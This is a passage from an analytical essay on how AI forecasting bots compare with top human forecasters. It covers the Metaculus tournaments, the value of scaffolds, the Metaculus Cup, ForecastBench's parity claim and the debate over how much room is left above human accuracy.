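For the first year, Metaculus's main advice was to use the best available model. Its top baseline bot came 4th of 55 in the first season and 6th of 44 in the second. It then came 1st of 45 in Q1 2025, running OpenAI's o1, and 2nd of 96 in Q2, running o3. Metaculus concluded from these rankings that scaffolds added little.

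But few other entrants were using o1 or o3. Wilson and Bash noted that most had avoided o1 because of its cost, and they could not say whether a good scaffold would have improved its performance. The early results showed that a strong model with a simple scaffold could beat weaker models with elaborate ones, but they gave little evidence of how much a scaffold improves a given model.

By Fall 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers surveyed were using a leading model, and the best baseline bot came 14th of 134. Metaculus concluded that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone has a good model. In Spring 2026 the best baseline bot came 18th of 173, about the same relative position, so the big change came between Q2 and Fall 2025.

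Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was worth about nine months of model progress. In Fall 2025, the five best scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat Metaculus's baseline GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. The scores of simple bots had been rising by about 0.9 points a month as companies released better models. Dividing the middle of the range, 8 points, by 0.9 gives about nine months, and the ends of the range give about six and twelve.

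Using the same model makes this much better evidence than the rankings. The estimate is still probably too high for a typical scaffold, because Metaculus chose the five bots that had done best, and some of their lead will have been luck. The baseline bot also has a modest scaffold, which searches for news and combines five forecasts, so the nine months are what the best makers added to that scaffold, not to a bare model.

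Differences in models weaken the Spring 2026 ranking as evidence that scaffolds help. Makers could switch to newer models during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten best-placed survey respondents used GPT-5.4, but the top baseline bot ran GPT-5.1. Some of the 17 bots that ranked above it may therefore have done so because of better models rather than better scaffolds.

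Seven of the top ten bot makers in Spring 2026 were hobbyists, including two of the top three. Hobbyists outnumber companies in the tournament, and Metaculus said that with so many trying, a few may simply have guessed a good design. In Fall 2025, development time for the top ten bots ranged from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work, although every respondent who reported at least 80 hours won some money. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, or roughly $460 for a season as long as Spring 2026.

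## Newsletters, the press and wider arguments about AI

Much of the popular coverage of AI forecasters was about the Metaculus Cup rather than the contest between the bots and the Pros. The Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that anyone can enter, and humans and bots share one leaderboard. In summer 2025 a bot from Mantic, a British start-up, finished in the top ten. When that Cup opened, participants had predicted that the best bot would score 40% of the top humans' average, but Mantic's scored over 80%. Toby Shevlane, Mantic's chief executive, told the press it was "kind of mind blowing". In the Q2 2025 bot tournament, which had just ended, the Pros had beaten the bots by the widest margin in the series.

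A high place in the Cup can mean less than it seems to, because most entrants answer only some of the questions. Metaculus has reported how its own simple bots placed in three Cups:

| Cup | Place among all entrants | Place among those who forecast over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

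In Fall 2025 the bot was in the top 5% of all entrants but slightly below the middle of the regular forecasters. Everyone who finished ahead of it was a regular, because the Cup adds up points and people who forecast only occasionally cannot collect many. In Spring 2026 a different Metaculus bot reached the top 3% overall but placed lower among the regulars than the Fall bot had. Twice as many people had entered, and most of the newcomers forecast too little to compete.

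Luck matters a great deal in a tournament of fifty questions. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gave the standings of the Summer 2026 Cup on 20 August, while it was still running. Bots held five of the top ten places, and the bot laertes was first with 661 points, 40 ahead of the leading human, benshindel. A forecaster who says 90% throughout for something that happens gains about 40 points on a rival who says 60%, so a single question could account for the whole lead. De Neufville rightly compared Cup results to exhibition matches.

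Luck also makes it hard for a bot to win. If twenty humans and five bots were all equally good, a human would win four Cups out of five on average. Humans took the top two places in the Spring 2026 Cup, but that did not show that the best people were still better than the best bots.

### De Neufville and Alexander

De Neufville, who writes a newsletter on forecasting, published "Language Models Still Can't Forecast" on 31 July 2025. He argued that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, which matched the tournament results at the time. A year later he thought the bots were close. He had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but dropped that objection once they were solving important open problems in mathematics.

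De Neufville had also come to think that judgement matters less in forecasting than he once believed. People often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long, while a bot can do the analysis. For one Cup question, a bot from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He estimated that a model could do in half an hour what would take him a week. He also listed bots' weaknesses, including web pages they cannot read, overconfidence and occasional mistakes with probability.

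These examples help explain how bots could forecast well, but they are not evidence of the bots' accuracy. De Neufville also disclosed that he had been working with Preseen. Eleven days after his post, Metaculus published the Spring 2026 results, which supported his conclusion much better than the Cup had.

In November 2025 Shevlane told de Neufville that in a few months it would "no longer be clear" that systems like Mantic's were worse than the Pros. By spring 2026 his prediction had come true for the bots as a team, but not yet for individual bots.

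Scott Alexander estimated the gap between the best bots and the Pros in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, on 2 July 2026. He extended Metaculus's trend line for simple bots to July, added nine months of progress for good scaffolds, and put the best bots at about 31 points and the Pros at 36. At 0.9 points a month, the bots would need five and a half months to gain five points, which is consistent with Alexander's "about six months".

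The inputs to Alexander's calculation are less certain than the division itself. Metaculus had projected that simple bots would catch the Pros around June 2027, and subtracting nine months gives September 2026, three or four months earlier than Alexander's estimate. The result depends even more on the value of a scaffold, for which Metaculus's figures ranged from 5 to 11 points. Alexander's method gives about nine months at 5 points and about two months at 11.

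Alexander's estimate of a five-point gap was nevertheless a good one for a single bot. In the Spring 2026 results, published two months later, the best bot was 4.5 points behind the Pro team. Alexander did not account for the gain from combining bots, which cut the gap to about one point.

His other evidence was weaker. Preseen's bot had come third in the Spring Cup, and he inferred that people and AIs were in "a statistical dead heat". A single third-place finish over fifty questions cannot establish that, and the same bot was 40th in the early standings of the Summer Cup. Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the Summer Cup and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030.

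Alexander also repeated a claim by Preseen's founder that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting market. Profits like that would show that a bot can find badly priced bets, but not that it forecasts better than the best people. Alexander pointed out that a bot, unlike a person, can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Founders whose bots lost money are also less likely to talk about it at a conference.

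Later in July, the New York Times podcast Hard Fork interviewed Preseen's chief executive, Veniamin Veselovsky, and put Alexander's essay on its reading list. Veselovsky described the Cup as a "World Cup of Forecasting", and co-host Kevin Roose said that AI systems were "in some cases" better than humans at prediction. Alexander, de Neufville and the podcast all relied to some extent on the same company and contest, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

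### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

Alexander's essay prompted the Forecasting Research Institute to report its own benchmark's results. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger had found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the models. They mentioned that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably matched top forecasters on ForecastBench.

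The highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each and combines the forecasts of several models. The superforecasters were slightly ahead of it overall, but if the two were equally accurate, a lead at least that large would occur 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. "Statistically indistinguishable" is a generous description of a 15% result, because a system somewhat worse than the superforecasters could easily produce it. The Institute did say that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

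In May, AI systems matched the superforecasters on the half of ForecastBench's questions that come from data series such as share prices. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above them on the other half, the market questions. The Institute considers these the better test because they often require judgement about one-off events.

Good Judgment disputed this, arguing that anyone could use sports statistics or climate data to approach two of the Institute's examples of market questions, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024 and had updated their forecasts very little, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work.

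That second objection is a good reason not to treat the benchmark as a test of superforecasters at their best. It is weaker against the wider claim that AI had caught up with top human teams, because the Metaculus Pros do discuss their forecasts and the bots nearly matched them in both 2026 seasons. Good Judgment was writing in July, before either result was public.

Good Judgment also suspected that the leading systems were mostly copying market prices, as GPT-4.5 had done when its forecasts correlated 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus compared the forecasts that ForecastBench's 527 forecasters made on market questions with the prices they had received. At least 442 forecasters did worse than the price, and none beat it by enough to rule out luck once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

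The company's evidence that its own forecasters can do so came from US interest-rate decisions. In a Financial Times backtest, an AI system that relied heavily on market prices did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, market prices implied a probability in the low 90s, and the AI's estimate briefly fell below 90%. The cut came, but this was only one decision, and all three forecasts had made it very likely. Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions, which would be better evidence.

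In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) gave the scores in October as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best AI systems. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened. Harford mainly cautioned that the people and the machines had answered different questions, two years apart. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

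Harford also argued that people learn from making forecasts. Philip Tetlock and colleagues have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, a benefit people miss if they only read a machine's answer. But they lose that benefit only if they would otherwise have made the forecast themselves. Alexander would never have hired a team of people to forecast whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040, but he paid $8 for a five-minute AI forecast. It gave a 7% chance, while a rival system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, and none of these can be checked for years.

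### How much room is left above the best humans

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligent AI in the near term, have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were especially confident that it would not outperform teams of people using simple automated tools. They reason that chess is unusual in how far machines can surpass people. In many other areas, they think, chance limits accuracy and people are already close to that limit.

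In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called forecasting "a great test case" for Kapoor and Narayanan's views on the limits of AI. He wrote that if bots match the best human forecasters and then stop improving, the two may also be right about persuasion and research, but if bots keep improving, people should worry about those skills too. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

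Parity is compatible with the prediction, which rules out only a meaningful lead for AI. We would also expect parity for a while if the bots were in the process of overtaking the human forecasters. The results from the two 2026 seasons are too imprecise to show which is happening. The bots gained one point between spring and summer, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. At 0.9 points a month they would have gained three or four points in that time, which fits the results about as well as no progress.

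Another year at that rate would add about eleven points, and a tournament of this size would probably be big enough to detect a bot lead that large. Alexander's timetable is therefore reasonable if the trend continues. If the bots end up only a point or two ahead, confirming their lead could take many seasons, and Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly say that it was not meaningful.

The Pros are a fairly good stand-in for the teams in the prediction, since they work together and top forecasters already use AI for research. The questions match the prediction less well, because many are about prices or companies rather than geopolitics. A plateau would also be weak evidence about research. Elections may be hard to predict because chance plays a large part in them, and that would not limit what AI can do in mathematics.

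Daniel Reeves has argued that forecasters have little accuracy left to gain. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on films' box-office revenue. If expert crowds improved so little on a simple model, perhaps most of the remaining error was chance.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that these percentages make the gains look smaller than they were. In the football data, a model using the teams' records did 0.8 percentage points better than one using only which team was at home, and the market did another 0.4 points better. The market's extra information was worth half as much as the teams' records. Leagues also use salary caps and drafts to keep games close, which makes sport unusually hard to predict.

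Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated the point about close games. When they looked only at games between winning and losing teams, the market's average error was 13.0 points and the simple model's was 13.5, so the advantage was still small. Alexander was not persuaded, because forecasters do much better on Metaculus questions. The Pros' Brier scores there are about 0.13 better than they would get by always answering 50%, compared with an advantage of 0.04 for prediction markets in football.

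This shows that world events are more predictable than football games, but it does not show that forecasts can get much better. The Pros still have a Brier score of about 0.12, and the comparison with football cannot show how much of that error is due to chance. Alexander made a better point in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, which was that a limit can be real but still a long way off. He noted that six-day weather forecasts have improved greatly since 1990, even though nobody can predict the weather six months ahead.

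He then estimated how good AI might become, on a scale where the Pros score about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improved on the best people by as much as markets had improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If it beat Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety says it beats ordinary superforecasters, it would reach 65. A comparison with chess programs' lead over grandmasters gave 85. The three scores correspond to forecasts of 54%, 56% and 62% for an event that will happen and that a good market puts at 50%.

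On Metaculus's head-to-head scale, 54% against 50% equals a lead of about 8 points, and 62% against 50% a lead of about 21. The top of Alexander's range would therefore be roughly as large as the Pros' lead over the bots in mid-2025, which is hard to dismiss. But all three estimates assume that AI will make some advance beyond the best people, which is the point in dispute, so they indicate only how large the lead might be if Kapoor and Narayanan are wrong. Alexander called the numbers napkin maths and put the odds that AI would go far beyond top humans at about 70–30.

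By 19 November, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. He cited ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, but not the Spring 2026 comparison with the Pros, which was better evidence than the Cup and had been public since September. For the Cup, he linked to an *Economist* article of 16 September with a weaker claim in its headline, that AI beats some of the best human forecasters.

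Twelve days later Wilson published the Summer 2026 result, in which the Pros led by 0.26 points. "Equal" is a fair reading of that number, though the data would also fit a lead of several points for either side. The tournament does not support "beat". Alexander also expected general models such as ChatGPT and Claude to match top humans by the end of the year, about six months earlier than Metaculus had projected for its simple bots.

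Alexander limited his claim to traditional questions because AI systems seemed weaker at the conditional forecasts policymakers often want, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander consulted thought they were still behind top superforecasters. Both people and AI systems are also weak at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year, and it then did. A single 5% event proves little, but Alexander wrote that top forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year.
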